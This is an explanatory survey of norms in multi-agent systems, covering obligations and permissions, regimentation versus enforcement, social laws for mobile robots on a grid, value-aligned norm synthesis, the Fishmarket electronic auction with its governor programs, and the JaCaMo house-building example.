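# Norms as a means of aligning multi-agent systems, from coordination rules to value-aligned norm synthesis

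## What norms are and why they became the usual way to govern collectives of agents

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. An agent is a program or person that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Since the early 1990s, researchers have commonly governed such groups with norms, which are explicit rules about what agents must, must not or may do. These rules are external to the agents, so a designer can write them without changing any agent's code. More recently, some researchers have begun to compute norms that promote human values such as equality, which is harder than designing norms that keep robots from colliding.

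### Agents, open systems and kinds of collective

An online marketplace is an example of a multi-agent system. A buyer's program looks for a second-hand bicycle, a seller's program quotes a price, and other programs arrange payment and delivery, but none can reach its goal alone. Each program reacts to its environment, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents, abilities that *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) takes from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

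The marketplace is also an open system, meaning that agents from different makers may join and leave it. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), which also uses commerce as an example, describes the consequences of openness. The agents decide for themselves whether to keep a rule, and the platform cannot control their motives. Some may be malicious or incompetent, and their goals may conflict because they act for different people. A software agent in such a market normally represents someone who bears the consequences when the agent breaks a rule, much as a business owner answers to the government for a filing that an accountant prepared.

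In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) calls norms the "traditional means" of mediating the behaviour of collectives, and gives organisations, communities and simple aggregates of individuals as examples. These collectives differ in what holds them together, and so in who can enforce a rule. An organisation has roles and shared goals. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out that norms usually address the role rather than the individual who fills it, so a warehouse can replace its night manager without rewriting the rules for night managers. In the lecture slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh (2024) identifies the threat of expulsion as an organisation's main power over its members.

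Members of a community share a practice or a resource, but not necessarily a goal. Boella and colleagues mention a virtual community of resource providers in which each provider may have its own norms, so someone has to decide when one provider's rules can authorise access under another's. Agents in an aggregate share even less. Cars that happen to reach the same junction, for example, have no membership to lose, so the threat of expulsion has little effect and the rules have to apply to everyone who uses the road.

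### What a norm contains

Suppose the marketplace has three rules: the seller must ship within three days of payment, nobody may list stolen goods, and the buyer may return the bicycle within two weeks. These are an obligation, a prohibition and a permission, the three forms that a norm can take. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) follow the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in saying that a complete rule should indicate whom it addresses, what action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether it commands, forbids or permits.

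Obligations and prohibitions can each be expressed in terms of the other. An obligation to ship is a prohibition on not shipping, and both mean that not shipping is not permitted. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, presents this equivalence as a basic relation of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

A programmer can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but Boella and colleagues doubt that this works for permissions. An explicit permission is more than the absence of a ban, because it limits what lower authorities can forbid. This matters in any system with more than one rule-maker. Grossi and colleagues illustrate it by retelling a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, in which King Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and his Minister later prohibits hunting for the whole week. Because the Minister can make law but cannot alter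 the king's permissions, his ban has no effect on Saturdays.

Rules like these are prescriptions, meaning that somebody issues them. A convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that spreads among agents without anyone issuing it. For example, sellers have a convention if most of them come to answer questions within the hour because slower ones lose sales. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011), a survey of the field, calls both "norms" and distinguishes them by whether they originate from an authority or from the agents' own interactions. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses the word only for prescriptions, which is clearer when the subject is rules that people design.

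### Rules that agents can break

In 1993 the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot argued that law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation are all normative systems. By this they meant any set of interacting agents, human or software, whose behaviour we can usefully regard as governed by norms. Logrippo accepts most of this account but prefers to apply the term to the norms alone, as do Boella and colleagues. In this narrower sense, a normative system is the set of norms in force, with every deadline and fine specified.

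In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library regulations at Imperial College, London, as their example. They argued that describing a normative system requires some form of deontic logic when the description has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. A borrower ought to return a book but may still have it. A specification that describes only correct behaviour is useless in that situation, which is when the library needs a rule. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa made the same complaint about software in 1993, in a passage that Boella and colleagues quote. They wrote that specifications often simply ruled out illegal behaviour, and so left open what should happen when it occurred.

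Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with distinguishing regimentation from enforcement. Regimentation means building the environment so that agents cannot break the norm. Noriega and colleagues remark that such a constraint looks more like a law of physics than a norm. Enforcement leaves violation possible, but somebody detects and sanctions it. To use an example from Andrighetto and colleagues, a railway can regiment the rule against riding without a ticket by putting a ticket gate across the platform, or enforce it with inspectors and fines.

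Designers cannot make every norm impossible to violate. Grossi and colleagues give the duty to return a library book within two weeks as an example of a norm that cannot be regimented, and Andrighetto and colleagues explain why obligations are the hard case. A designer can block a forbidden act, but guaranteeing a required act would mean forcing the agent to perform it, and an autonomous agent makes its own decisions. Designers also cannot control what happens outside the computer system. A bank can keep every account in its database from going below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance.

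Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the limiting case of enforcement, where the system detects every violation. This is convenient for a simulation, but it holds only if the sanction outweighs what the agent gains from the violation. An agent that is certain to be fined may still break the norm if the fine is small. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that always speeds because its rich owner wants to show people that he or she doesn't care about fines.

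Grossi and colleagues report that, where both methods are available, researchers usually assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient, though few have examined this formally. They also describe an intermediate method, which lets an action happen and undoes it if it turns out to break the norm. For example, plain regimentation can prevent sixes only by banning all throws of the die, while a rollback lets everyone throw and undoes only the sixes.

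Software makes regimentation easy. When a service moves online, its operator can make every old rule impossible to break. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that taking away people's ability to disobey can violate their basic rights. They add that the operator also loses information, because agents who break a rule on purpose may be showing that the rule is bad.

### Why designers turned to norms

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems, held in April 2005, and published an early definition of these systems. Under their definition, such a system has explicit norms, its agents can decide whether to follow them, and the system specifies how and how far the agents may change them. The definition does not depend on how the agents work internally.

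That omission is deliberate, because the host of a platform often cannot access the internals of agents that other people wrote. Montes and Sierra base their case for norms on this. They grant that putting values into each agent's own reasoning would make its behaviour easy to explain, but this requires full access to the agent's architecture. Norms need no such access, but they do need a host who can perceive what the agents do, manage their identities and hold somebody liable. Noriega and colleagues count all of these among the conditions that make norms useful. Where such conditions fail, rules may apply with no ready means of enforcing them, as between strangers who meet through the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. Openness is the best reason for using norms, but it also weakens them. Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson concluded, in a paper that Boella and colleagues summarise,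 that the more open a society of agents is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers for norm-governed behaviour.

Rules that everyone knows beforehand also reduce the need to bargain. Two robots that meet in a corridor can negotiate each time over who gives way, or they can both keep right. Researchers in the 1990s used this idea to design traffic laws for mobile robots. Andrighetto and colleagues cite the economists' argument that norms lower transaction costs by coordinating expectations when several stable arrangements are possible and the parties need only settle on the same one. Hollander and Wu note that a norm also reduces the set of actions an agent must search. These benefits depend on the situation recurring, and Noriega and colleagues see no need to regulate a one-off encounter. Hollander and Wu warn that even in repeated encounters, a norm can be acceptable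 without being the best solution available.

Norms also preserve the agents' autonomy. For Boella and colleagues, the problem of multi-agent research is to make the whole system efficient while respecting individual autonomy, and central control, the obvious solution, gravely damages that autonomy. A norm with a sanction leaves the decision with the agent. Agents need this freedom because, as Slavkovik and colleagues argue, a designer can write constraints for every situation only in a small, controlled environment. Elsewhere, some agent will meet a case the designer missed, and the responsible act will be to break the rule. In their example, a user orders a robot guide dog forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way.

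This freedom works only if the agents can recognise norms and respond to sanctions, and if somebody sets the sanctions well. Agents ignore a penalty that is too light. Grossi and colleagues point out that a penalty that is too heavy doesn't deter further violations, because after the first one the agent has nothing left to lose.

Keeping the rules separate from the agents also has an engineering benefit, because people can read, check and amend the rules without having to work through the agents' code. The important checks, which Logrippo describes, are whether the norms cover every case and whether they contradict one another. For example, a hospital policy may bar the accounting department from seeing the health history in a patient's record. An auditor can compare that policy with the access rules in the hospital's software without examining any other program.

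Grossi and colleagues accept that designers can often specify and verify norms and agents independently, but only if the norms are set before the system runs. When agents create norms while it is running, a designer can specify only how the system implements them. Checking the rules takes less work than checking the agents, but it also proves less, because even when the rules are consistent, a new norm can change agents' behaviour in ways that nobody expected.

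Finally, people and organisations already live by norms. Boella and colleagues reason that because norms are a key element of human social intelligence, they may be essential for artificial agents that collaborate with humans. Much software also has to satisfy human rules anyway. For example, Grossi and colleagues ask whether a hospital follows medical regulations and whether a bank complies with the Basel 2 rules on banking.

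It is unclear how far the analogy holds. Many human norms work through social standing, so someone who fails to help a friend loses status in the group. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that the usual agent models consist of beliefs, desires and intentions, with no social attitudes that such a loss could affect. Logrippo finds that the word "forbidden" also differs in meaning, since in computing it generally means that a behaviour will not happen, whereas lawyers expect some people to break the rules. The analogy is most reliable where the sanction affects the person behind the program, as a fine or a closed account does.

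In 2011 Hollander and Wu described social norms as one leading solution to the problem of controlling open systems, and in 2026 Slavkovik and colleagues still call their use typical. Both judgements come from inside the field. Noriega and colleagues admitted in 2013 that few applications existed, and they filled out their list with ordinary systems such as eBay, PayPal and Wikipedia, which have rules and many participants but were not always built by agent researchers, so the tradition Osman refers to is mainly one of research.

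### From coordination to values

Within that tradition, the purpose of the rules has changed. Montes and Sierra recount that researchers first wrote prescriptive norms so that teams of robots could work together without conflict. Later work added methods for revising the norms while an open system is running, still for coordination. Researchers have only recently tried to use norms to bring moral values into a system, although the idea of linking norms and values is older. In the 2013 volume by Andrighetto and colleagues, a moral norm is already one that promotes shared values when agents follow it.

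Most of this literature takes its account of values from social psychology. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs that are inseparably tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals and motivate action. Values also transcend specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms. For example, a rule that sellers must charge every buyer the same price is a norm that reflects the value of equality. A value system consists of the values a person or group holds and their relative importance.

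Montes and Sierra keep the parts of Schwartz's theory that a computer scientist can use, namely that values are beliefs, apply across situations, refer to desirable goals and serve as standards of judgement, but they leave out the role of feeling. Because a value is abstract, it needs a concrete goal in each setting before anyone can measure it. In tax policy, equality may mean that wealth is redistributed, and in a household it may mean that partners split the chores evenly. The designer can then score the states that a set of norms leads to by how close they come to the goal, and search for the norms that score best. Researchers call the automatic generation of such a set norm synthesis, and they call a norm value-aligned if it promotes the chosen value.

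Osman places this work within a larger aim called value awareness. A value-aware system identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Norm synthesis is a way to get a collective to abide by a value system. For individual agents, researchers tend to study decision-making instead, and some want the agents to reason about values. Osman considers the work on explanation underdeveloped.

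Somebody has to decide what a value means, whichever level the designer works on. Income inequality alone can be measured with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas. Montes and Sierra give the system designer complete control over the meaning. Osman would rather learn it from the people concerned, by asking them or observing what they do, since it can vary with time, context and person.

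## Traffic laws for mobile robots, designed in advance

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford University planned to put about a hundred mobile robots into a new building. Members of the department would each program their own robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) used this plan in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* to introduce a problem they had been working on since at least 1992. Existing software could steer one robot around a building. With a hundred robots, paths cross, bottlenecks form, and one robot may carry off an object that another needs.

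### Two ways of avoiding collisions without laws

One solution is central control, in which a single programmer writes the code for every robot as if the fleet were one machine. This was the usual approach in robotics. Shoham and Tennenholtz reject it because one person is unlikely to control all the robots in such a building, and would have to reprogram the whole fleet whenever a robot joined or left. The programmer would also still need a way to make the robots' programs work together.

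The opposite solution is to let everyone program their robots freely and settle conflicts as they arise. Robots on a collision course could negotiate or appeal to a central traffic controller. But without restraints set beforehand, conflicts may be frequent enough to overwhelm the controller or force the robots to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz accept that controllers and negotiation are useful, but want to reduce the need for them.

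A social law is a set of restrictions that the designer fixes before the system runs. Under a keep-right law, each programmer gives up every plan that involves driving on the left, and in return can assume that no other robot will drive there. The designer's task is to find a law between central programming, which amounts to dictating every move, and free programming, which amounts to forbidding nothing.

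### Two laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz test the idea with *m* robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Robots collide if they occupy the same cell. A move normally takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. The robots receive destinations at random times and have to reach them but not stay there.

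Suppose first that the robots cannot sense one another. The first traffic law sends them all around a single loop that passes through every cell. On a grid four cells wide, a robot starting in the top right corner follows this route:

1. It moves left along the top row to the wall and drops to the row below.
2. It moves right as far as the third column and drops again.
3. It moves left to the wall and drops to the bottom row.
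4. It moves right to the last column and climbs that column back to the top.

The loop has 16 cells. Because every robot advances one cell per tick, the gaps between robots never change and no robot hits another. Every robot also reaches every destination, but sometimes very slowly. A robot in the third column of the second row from the top needs 15 steps to reach the cell immediately to its left. The longest trip grows with the square of the grid's width, so on a grid 100 cells wide it takes 9,999 steps.

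This law prevents collisions by leaving the robots no choice of route. Forbidding all movement would be a simpler way to prevent them, but no robot would reach its destination. Looser rules create other problems. For example, if robots only have to give way to traffic from the right, four of them can reach a crossing together and wait for one another forever.

The second traffic law gives the robots more freedom, but it requires them to detect others in neighbouring cells. It also assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of the grid's width. Imagine ten robots on a grid 100 cells wide. The designer marks out main roads that divide the grid into blocks 2*m* cells wide, which is 20 cells here. A trip then goes as follows:

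1. The robot travels on one-way roads. Odd-numbered rows run right and even-numbered rows left, while odd-numbered columns run down and even-numbered columns up.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and a tie goes to the robot travelling on a column. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times, *k*, before it leaves the roads.
3. The robot enters the block that contains its destination at the left end of the lowest row and drives towards the right end. When it gets there, or finds another robot directly ahead, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *ckm* ticks.
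4. From the right end, it crosses to a fixed point on the far side of the block in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, which is 38 here. It chooses its own route, so it can pass through its destination. It then leaves the block by a prescribed path.

The fixed length of the crossing keeps the robots apart inside a block, since a robot that entered earlier is always nearer the far point than one that entered later. The long wait gives earlier robots time to finish. A waiting robot can switch off its engine, so it uses almost no energy during the delay.

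Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur under this law, and that a robot which could reach its goal in *t* ticks on an empty grid can always reach it in *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) ticks. The o(*n*) term covers delays that become negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A trip of 100 steps on the 100-cell grid therefore takes about 300 ticks plus these smaller delays, roughly three times as long as without other robots. The bound is weaker for short trips because the 2*n* term doesn't shrink with the distance. A robot going to a cell five steps away may take more than 200 ticks, most of them spent waiting.

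If restarting adds little time, with *c* around 1.5, the designer can drop the long wait, and a trip takes only about *ct* ticks. Shoham and Tennenholtz infer that building robots that lose little time accelerating may matter more than giving them sophisticated communication. They describe the grid as idealised, and they offer proofs but no trials on physical robots.

### Useful laws and how hard they are to find

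The general theory replaces the grid with any system of agents that have states and actions. A constraint pairs an action with the condition under which an agent may not take it. For example, a constraint could forbid moving left on an odd-numbered row of the main roads. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. The law also helps an agent predict the results of its actions. A car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car, but under suitable traffic rules it will complete the turn.

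The designer next chooses the focal states, the situations that agents may need to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a lawful plan that is certain to reach the second, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Each added prohibition makes other agents more predictable, which helps an agent plan, but it also removes actions that the plan might need.

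Both traffic laws are useful in this sense, although robots following the first can take thousands of steps to do what they could do in a few hundred under the second. The definition requires only that agents can reach their goals, however many steps that takes. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) therefore studied how to choose among useful laws, preferring those that are simple and restrict the agents least.

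Finding even one useful law is NP-complete in general. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed law, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The difficulty is that the number of candidate laws doubles with each prohibition the designer can include or leave out, so 30 possible prohibitions give over a billion candidates.

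Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that designing a law can be as hard as solving a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x or y or not z", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. In their proof, an agent must pass through a row of states, one for each condition. It can advance by taking the action for any of that condition's three options, but the action "x" works only if the law forbids the action "not x", and vice versa. A law that gets the agent to the end of the row therefore solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding laws would solve all such puzzles quickly, along with every other problem in the class NP.

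Shoham and Tennenholtz identify conditions that make the search tractable, meaning that the time it takes grows only as a power of the number of states, *N*. First, the number of transitions that can change any given state must be small, of the order of log *N*. That alone is not enough, and the system must also meet three further conditions:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
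- Between any two focal states, the agent has a plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Between any two focal states, the agent has a plan of no more than about log *N* / log log *N* steps.

If the designer drops any one of the three conditions, the problem becomes NP-complete again. The conditions are demanding. For example, a warehouse where any cell can be a destination violates the first, because the number of destinations grows with the grid.

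The search is also tractable when an agent's state divides into a few independent parts, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position. Each part must have a limited number of possible values, and how it changes must depend on only a few laws. For example, a law about shutting windows does not affect where a robot ends up after it moves.

Designers can also use the structure of a particular problem. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that generates useful laws for grids with obstacles anywhere, as long as blocking a single cell never cuts one part of the grid off from another. A slow search may be acceptable because the designer needs to find the law only once, before the robots start, but the problem can still grow too large for any computer.

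### What the designer has to assume

To design a law in advance, the designer must know which states and actions are possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that this sometimes fails, because the designer doesn't know what the agents will be like or because the agents change over time. Later researchers dealt with such cases by generating norms while the system was running.

Even when the designer knows every state, a law that looks only at the current state can be inadequate. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a producer that can make one item at a time and two customers who both keep asking for it. A law that forbids serving one customer shuts that customer out whenever the situation recurs, but without any prohibition the producer may serve the same customer forever. A law with memory solves this by making the customers take turns. However,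 finding such laws is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required grows exponentially in the worst case.

The theory also takes the agents' goals as given. A useful law must let agents reach every focal state on the designer's list, but the definition of usefulness provides no way to rank these goals. Under the second traffic law, a robot carrying a blood sample would have to wait at a junction behind a robot carrying stationery that got there first. A designer who objected would have to write a different law, which the definition would give no reason to prefer.

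Shoham and Tennenholtz considered obedience a harder assumption to relax. Under the first traffic law, if one robot stops, the next one round the loop will hit it, because neither can sense the other. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, some may have no good reason to follow a law. He proposed stable laws, which are irrational to break.

In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) object that such a law does not always exist. Even when one does, some agents will break it irrationally, as a computer virus might, or by accident because a message about the rules never arrived. They therefore ask how much disobedience there can be before a law stops working. In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three computers, and the law tells an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all on its next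 turn. Two of the agents need the printer, and if either keeps it, the other can never finish. The law works if both of them comply and at least one of the other two agents does too, since those two could otherwise each keep a scanner.

Other researchers studied social laws in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. Designers can use it to write more discriminating laws, such as one that lets a robot enter a corridor only if the robots already inside could still get out. Galimullin and Kuijer's *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* proves that finding laws with ATL conditions is NP-complete, as it is for laws with simpler conditions.

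Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, extend the logic to agents that can break the rules. With their version, a designer can work out what one group can guarantee if its members obey and the others do not, or the reverse. They define seven types of compliance, ranging from full obedience to deliberate disobedience, and show that checking a system is almost as easy as in the original logic.

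Knobbout and Dastani give the example of two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for only one. Each driver can wait or go, and if both go, the trains crash. Without norms, neither driver can guarantee that both trains get through. Knobbout and Dastani add one norm against both trains entering together and another against the second driver waiting when the first train has not yet passed. If the second driver obeys, the first can ensure that both trains get through safely by waiting. But a second driver who obeys cannot stop the first from going too, which would cause a crash and break the norm against entering together.

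## An electronic fish auction and a house-building organisation

In an online market, agents act only by sending messages, so the operator can make a rule unbreakable by refusing every message that breaks it. In the 1990s, researchers at an artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona used this idea to build an electronic version of the fish auction at Blanes, a small port on the Catalan coast. Pablo Noriega described the auction and the software in his 1997 doctoral thesis. The software was an early electronic institution, which d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues present in *Communicating Open Systems* as the computational counterpart of institutions that coordinate people.

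JaCaMo, a later platform for programming multi-agent systems, comes with an example in which contractors build a house. Its norms are almost the opposite of the auction's. They give each contractor a task to finish by a deadline, and the contractor can fail to do so.

### The rules at Blanes

About 70 boats landed fish at Blanes, and the fishermen's guild sold the catch in a market hall twice a day. The price of each lot started high and fell quickly until a buyer accepted it. At the electronic sessions, buyers accepted the displayed price by pressing the only button on a remote control. They could walk around inspecting the fish, or bid from the bar upstairs if they wanted to hide their interest.

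Nobody had written the rules down, so Noriega reconstructed them from visits and interviews. Some were structural, meaning the equipment applied them automatically. For example, if two buyers pressed their buttons at the same moment, the system detected the collision and put the lot up again at a price 20% higher. Neither buyer could withdraw the bid, and the auctioneer could not favour anyone. In the terms used so far, the guild had regimented this rule.

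Other rules depended on the staff's judgement. The guild guaranteed payment to the boats, so a buyer's remote control stopped working when her credit ran out. But she might be the buyer willing to pay most. She could call out to the auctioneer, who could have her credit raised and sell the lot again by voice. He might refuse if she was a bad payer or asked too often.

The guild also required sellers to sort fish into lots by quality, and it had three ways of catching cheats. A staff member called the admitter examined and tagged every box. The auctioneer could split a lot that looked uneven, and a buyer who had been tricked could return the fish for a new sale. Each successive check took more of the market's time and did more damage to the seller's price and reputation. Noriega accepted that some sellers might still find cheating worthwhile.

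Another rule prohibited sellers from selling fish outside the hall. Sellers had a motive to break it because sales inside carried a 14% tax and a 2% commission. The guild had no way to stop them itself and relied on the tax authorities.

### One lot's path through the electronic market

Noriega's model of the auction, which he called Fishmarket, represents everything participants do as messages. Each message has a speaker, one or more listeners, content, a time and one of eight types, such as a request, an offer or a declaration.

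Outside agents can take only two roles, buyer and seller. The market's staff agents fill the other six: boss, auctioneer, buyer admitter, buyer manager, seller admitter and seller manager. Buyers and sellers never send messages to one another.

The model divides the auction into ten scenes. A scene is an activity with a fixed set of roles and a protocol, which specifies the messages that each role may send at each point. A map called the performative structure specifies which scene an agent may enter next. A lot of prawns would go through the market like this:

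1. **Registration.** The seller's agent enters the reception room and asks the seller admitter to accept the prawns. The admitter lists them with a starting price and a reserve price, below which the market will not sell. (The real auction had no reserve prices.)
2. **Admission of buyers.** A buyer's agent registers with the buyer admitter, opens a credit line with the buyer manager and moves to the auction hall.
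3. **Bidding.** The auctioneer announces the goods and offers the prawns at the starting price. Each buyer has a short, fixed time in which to bid or stay silent. If nobody bids, the auctioneer offers the prawns at the next price down, and it withdraws them if the price reaches the reserve.
4. **Collisions.** If several buyers bid at the same price, the auctioneer raises the price and starts again. Buyers with similar programs could collide forever, so after a set number of collisions the auctioneer picks one of them at random.
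5. **The credit check.** When there is a single bidder, the auctioneer asks the buyer manager whether it can pay. If it can, the manager charges its account and the auctioneer declares the prawns sold. If it can't, the market fines it in proportion to the price and puts the prawns up again at a higher price. A buyer that cannot even pay the fine is out of the market.
6. **Settlement.** The seller's agent collects its money in the back office. The buyer's agent has to pass through the delivery room and clear its account before it can leave.

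The guild let people come and go as they liked, but Noriega let agents enter or leave the electronic hall only between bidding rounds, to give all buyers the same opportunity.

The credit check in Fishmarket is surprising because the system is known for regimentation. At Blanes, buyers without credit could not bid because their remote controls did not work. Fishmarket lets them bid and then fines them, so it enforces a rule that the physical auction regimented.

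### The governor

The remote controls at Blanes gave Noriega the idea for the governor, a program that stands between an outside agent and the market. The market owns the governors and attaches one to each agent. All messages to and from the agent pass through its governor. If an agent's message suits its role and the current state of the scene, the governor sends it on. Otherwise the message has no effect, as when a buyer tries to bid before the auctioneer has named a price.

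Noriega suggests that, besides filtering, a governor could take a default action when an agent misses a deadline, and could negotiate with or sanction an agent that tries to misbehave.

The market works without access to the agents' code, so traders can keep their strategies secret. A designer can also prove properties of the market without knowing who will join. Noriega argues that no governed agent can bid too early, delay the auction or impersonate another buyer, however its owner has programmed it.

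He wanted such guarantees for legal as well as technical reasons. Many people in the 1990s distrusted online trade because they did not know who would be held responsible for a broken contract. If an auditor could certify that a trader's agent had followed the rules and that the auction house had failed to enforce them, the trader could in principle sue and win.

Building each market separately would take a lot of work, so *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) introduced a general-purpose program that reads the specification of any electronic institution and enforces its rules while agents interact. The designer prepares the specification in a graphical editor called ISLANDER. The approach has recently attracted interest again, and *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses governance graphs to model electronic institutions for AI agents.

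### What a governor cannot control

A governor can check messages but not the contents of a box of prawns. If the admitter records stale prawns as fresh, the buyer is cheated even though every message in the sale can be legal. Noriega, Padget and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Artificial Socio-Cognitive Systems*, set a general condition that the objects and commitments inside an institution must correspond to those in the world, and that the agents who make commitments there must be entitled to carry them out. Somebody has to check this by other means, as the admitter at Blanes did by examining the boxes.

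Traders can also make agreements outside the auction. Two buyers might agree by telephone not to compete for squid and still send only legal messages. Noriega deliberately left such coalitions out of the protocol because he considered them outside the market.

Regimenting an obligation would mean forcing an agent to act. Fishmarket avoids this for payment by having the buyer manager take the price from an account that the buyer has already opened. This works for money that the market controls, but it would not work for a duty such as repairing a boat, which somebody has to carry out.

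The model also leaves little room for discretion. Its auctioneer cannot extend credit mid-round to a trusted customer, or slow down because the buyers have lost interest. Noriega thought that the electronic equipment at Blanes had probably made the auction fairer and more reliable but somewhat less flexible. He did not regard less discretion as an improvement in itself. For instance, the human auctioneer chose how long to pause between lots, and Noriega saw no reason to automate this because it probably harmed nobody.

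### Software buyers in real auctions

The researchers later applied the idea to real fish auctions. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that lets software agents bid against the people in the hall without changing the existing auction rules. Each human buyer must first register with an auction house, which can then admit an agent to bid on that person's behalf.

Speed is a problem because the price falls four steps a second, so the system splits the work between two agents. The buyer's agent decides which lot it wants and the most it will pay, and sends this limit to a staff agent that runs on the auction house's computers. The staff agent waits for the price to fall to the limit and then bids.

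Cuni and colleagues show this in a run with two auction houses, Tarragona and Vilanova. Three software buyers set limits of 12.50, 12 and 10 euros for one lot of sardines at Tarragona. When the price dropped to 12.40, the first offer below the highest limit, the staff agent for the 12.50 buyer accepted. That buyer got three of the four boxes it wanted and could look for the fourth in either port.

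Both auction houses took part in a pilot funded by the European Union, and Cuni and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the system was entering commercial use. They expected remote buyers to increase competition and so raise the prices fishermen received, but they give no sales figures. They tested the bidding strategies in simulation, and some users checked whether the agents' bids were reasonable. This is good evidence that governed agents can take part in a working auction, but it does not show that anyone earned more.

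By 2006 an information system based on the same approach was running in ten hotels with 2,040 rooms. Its agents handled workflows, forms and databases for the system's users, which is easier than operating in a market full of competitors.

### Building a house with obligations

JaCaMo combines a language for programming agents, a way of building the environment they share, and a model of organisations called Moise. In its house-building example, an agent called Giacomo wants a house on his plot. He first hires contractors by auction, with each job going to the lowest bidder. He then has to get them to do the work in the right order, although he did not write their programs.

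A Moise organisation has three parts. The structural part defines roles and groups. The house-building example has one group, with a house owner and contractors such as a bricklayer, a roofer, a plumber and a painter. The designer states how many agents may fill each role and which roles one agent can hold together.

The functional part defines the goals. The contractors must prepare the site, lay the floors and build the walls, in that order. They can then work on the roof, windows and doors at the same time. The plumbing, wiring and exterior painting follow, and the interior painting comes last. The designer groups these goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on all of its goals.

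The normative part connects roles to missions. One norm obliges the bricklayer to commit to the mission of building the walls, and another obliges the owner to commit to managing the project. Because this part is separate, if Giacomo wants the roofer to fit the windows as well, the designer can change the norm without changing the building plan.

A norm is general, and it creates a separate obligation for each agent to which it applies. Suppose a firm wins the contract for the walls and its agent becomes the bricklayer:

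1. Once the group has enough members and takes charge of the project, the platform creates an obligation for the bricklayer to commit to the wall-building mission by a deadline. The bricklayer fulfils it by committing.
2. There is nothing to build on yet. When an agent reports that the floors are ready, the platform creates a second obligation, to finish the walls within the time that the plan allows.
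3. The bricklayer's agent learns of this obligation and decides what to do. Its programmer may have made it adopt every obligation as a goal, or may have made it look for better-paid work first.
4. If the agent reports the walls finished in time, it has fulfilled the obligation, and work on the roof, windows and doors can begin. If the deadline passes first, the platform records a violation. If the reason for the obligation disappears, perhaps because Giacomo abandons the project, the obligation lapses and nobody is at fault.

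Moise still regiments some actions. For example, an agent cannot take a role that is already full or commit to a mission that its role doesn't cover. The platform can prevent these actions because they change only the organisation's own records, which it controls completely, unlike the physical building work.

### Who applies the sanction

In the basic version of Moise, the platform records a violation and makes it known, but the agents decide whether and how to respond. A programmer could have Giacomo's agent withhold payment, hire another bricklayer or do nothing. Later versions of the norm language let a designer attach a sanction to the norm itself, such as a fine for missing the deadline, but an agent or some other part of the system still has to collect the fine.

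Fishmarket gives this job to its staff agents, which follow fixed rules, so a buyer can work out in advance the penalty for bidding without enough credit. Giacomo, however, has his own interests and might tolerate a late wall because replacing the bricklayer would take longer. A bricklayer who realises this has less reason to hurry.

An agent that chooses its sanctions can respond to circumstances the designer did not foresee, but it can also favour some agents over others. Noriega considered this danger at Blanes, where a buyer might conspire with the staff who granted extra credit. He thought that supervision by the guild and rivalry between buyers would limit the risk, and that ordinary insurance and legal remedies could deal with what remained. Software agents would need similar checks, such as a right of appeal or a record of past sanctions that others can inspect.

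### Predictability, flexibility and the cost of watching

Before the electronic auction opens, its designer can list every sequence of messages that the protocol allows, and so knows that no sale will skip the credit check. The outcome still depends on what the buyers want to pay. The designer of the house-building organisation knows the order of the stages and who should do each one, but whether a wall goes up on time depends on the bricklayer.

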